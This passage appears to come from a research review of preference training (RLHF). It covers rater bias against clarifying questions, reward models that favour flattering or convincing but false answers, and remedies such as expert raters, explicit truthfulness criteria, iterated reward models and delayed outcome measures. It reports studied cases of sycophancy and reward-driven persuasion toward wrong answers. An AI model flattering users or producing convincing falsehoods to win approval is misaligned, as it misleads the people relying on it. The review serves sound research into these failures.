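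Three days later, 65% of the first group could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Only 159 people answered that survey, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

The low ratings may have been reasonable. People spent 11 more minutes on a brief that was slightly better, and someone with a deadline might prefer the quicker assistant. Each person also used only one version of the assistant for the first brief, so they couldn't see how much worse their work might have been without the questions. The benefit for the second brief was even harder to foresee when they gave their ratings.

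Kewenig and colleagues changed the interface but did not train the model on these ratings. A developer who trained on them would reward the model for drafting immediately rather than asking questions first. Meta's thumbs-up data had the same bias against clarifying questions.

### Where preferences led to better results

Preference training has also improved results that don't depend on approval. The repaired reading experiment is a clear example, because the reward came from ordinary users' choices, while accuracy was measured against an answer key. Accuracy rose 23 points, but the model started at chance, and Chandna and colleagues think more supervised training would have given it a better start. The gain therefore probably overstates what RLHF would add to a well-trained supervised model.

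RLHF also made InstructGPT much more likely to give answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA. Claude 2's reward model sometimes gave flattering responses higher scores, but selecting responses by its scores still reduced two kinds of sycophancy.

People's preferences reveal a good deal about which responses are accurate, especially when people can recognise a mistake. Preferences are a poor guide to helpfulness mainly when raters lack time or knowledge, when training takes the model far beyond the responses they compared, or when the benefit of a response comes later.

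### Better raters, criteria and outcomes

If hurried or poorly informed raters are the problem, developers can pay for better ones. OpenAI did this after its 2019 model learned to copy sentences, and its next summaries were much better, but it had also changed the models and data. RedNote checked its AI judge against experts and improved its search answers, but it also made several changes at once, so neither case shows how much expertise helped.

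Wen and colleagues' results suggest that careful judgements are not enough. Their task-specific reward model was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit, yet the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose by 24 percentage points, about as much as with the Chatbot Arena reward. The task-specific model was not given the passage, so it could learn what convincing arguments looked like but could not check whether they were true.

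Explicit criteria have somewhat better support. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored it. Responses chosen by these scores were consistently less sycophantic than those chosen by the reward model without the request. But a judge can apply a criterion only if it can tell when a response meets it. In a test on the hardest misconceptions, the researchers drew 4,096 responses from a model told to be sycophantic. When a scorer that always identified the truth correctly chose among them, about 25% of the chosen responses were sycophantic, compared with about 75% for the unmodified reward model.

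The evidence is strongest for criteria that a program can check, as when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness. Most requests for advice or writing have no such test, but developers can at least collect new comparisons as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final true score by β·d·log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. New comparisons also would not correct mistakes that the raters keep making.

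Using later outcomes as the score would address delayed benefits most directly, but this approach has the least evidence. After withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not publish a test of a model trained that way. Meta considered its predictions of user behaviour too biased to use as direct rewards for its social characters.

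Later outcomes are also hard to collect. About half of the people in the Microsoft experiment did not complete the survey three days later, even with a chance of extra pay. Detecting an effect the size of the one on their first briefs takes about 190 people in each group, at the usual standard of an 80% chance of a significant result. A study of that size is practical for choosing between two versions of an assistant, but training needs a score for each of many thousands of responses. Developers could use occasional outcome studies to check whether a score that is faster to collect still tracks real benefit.
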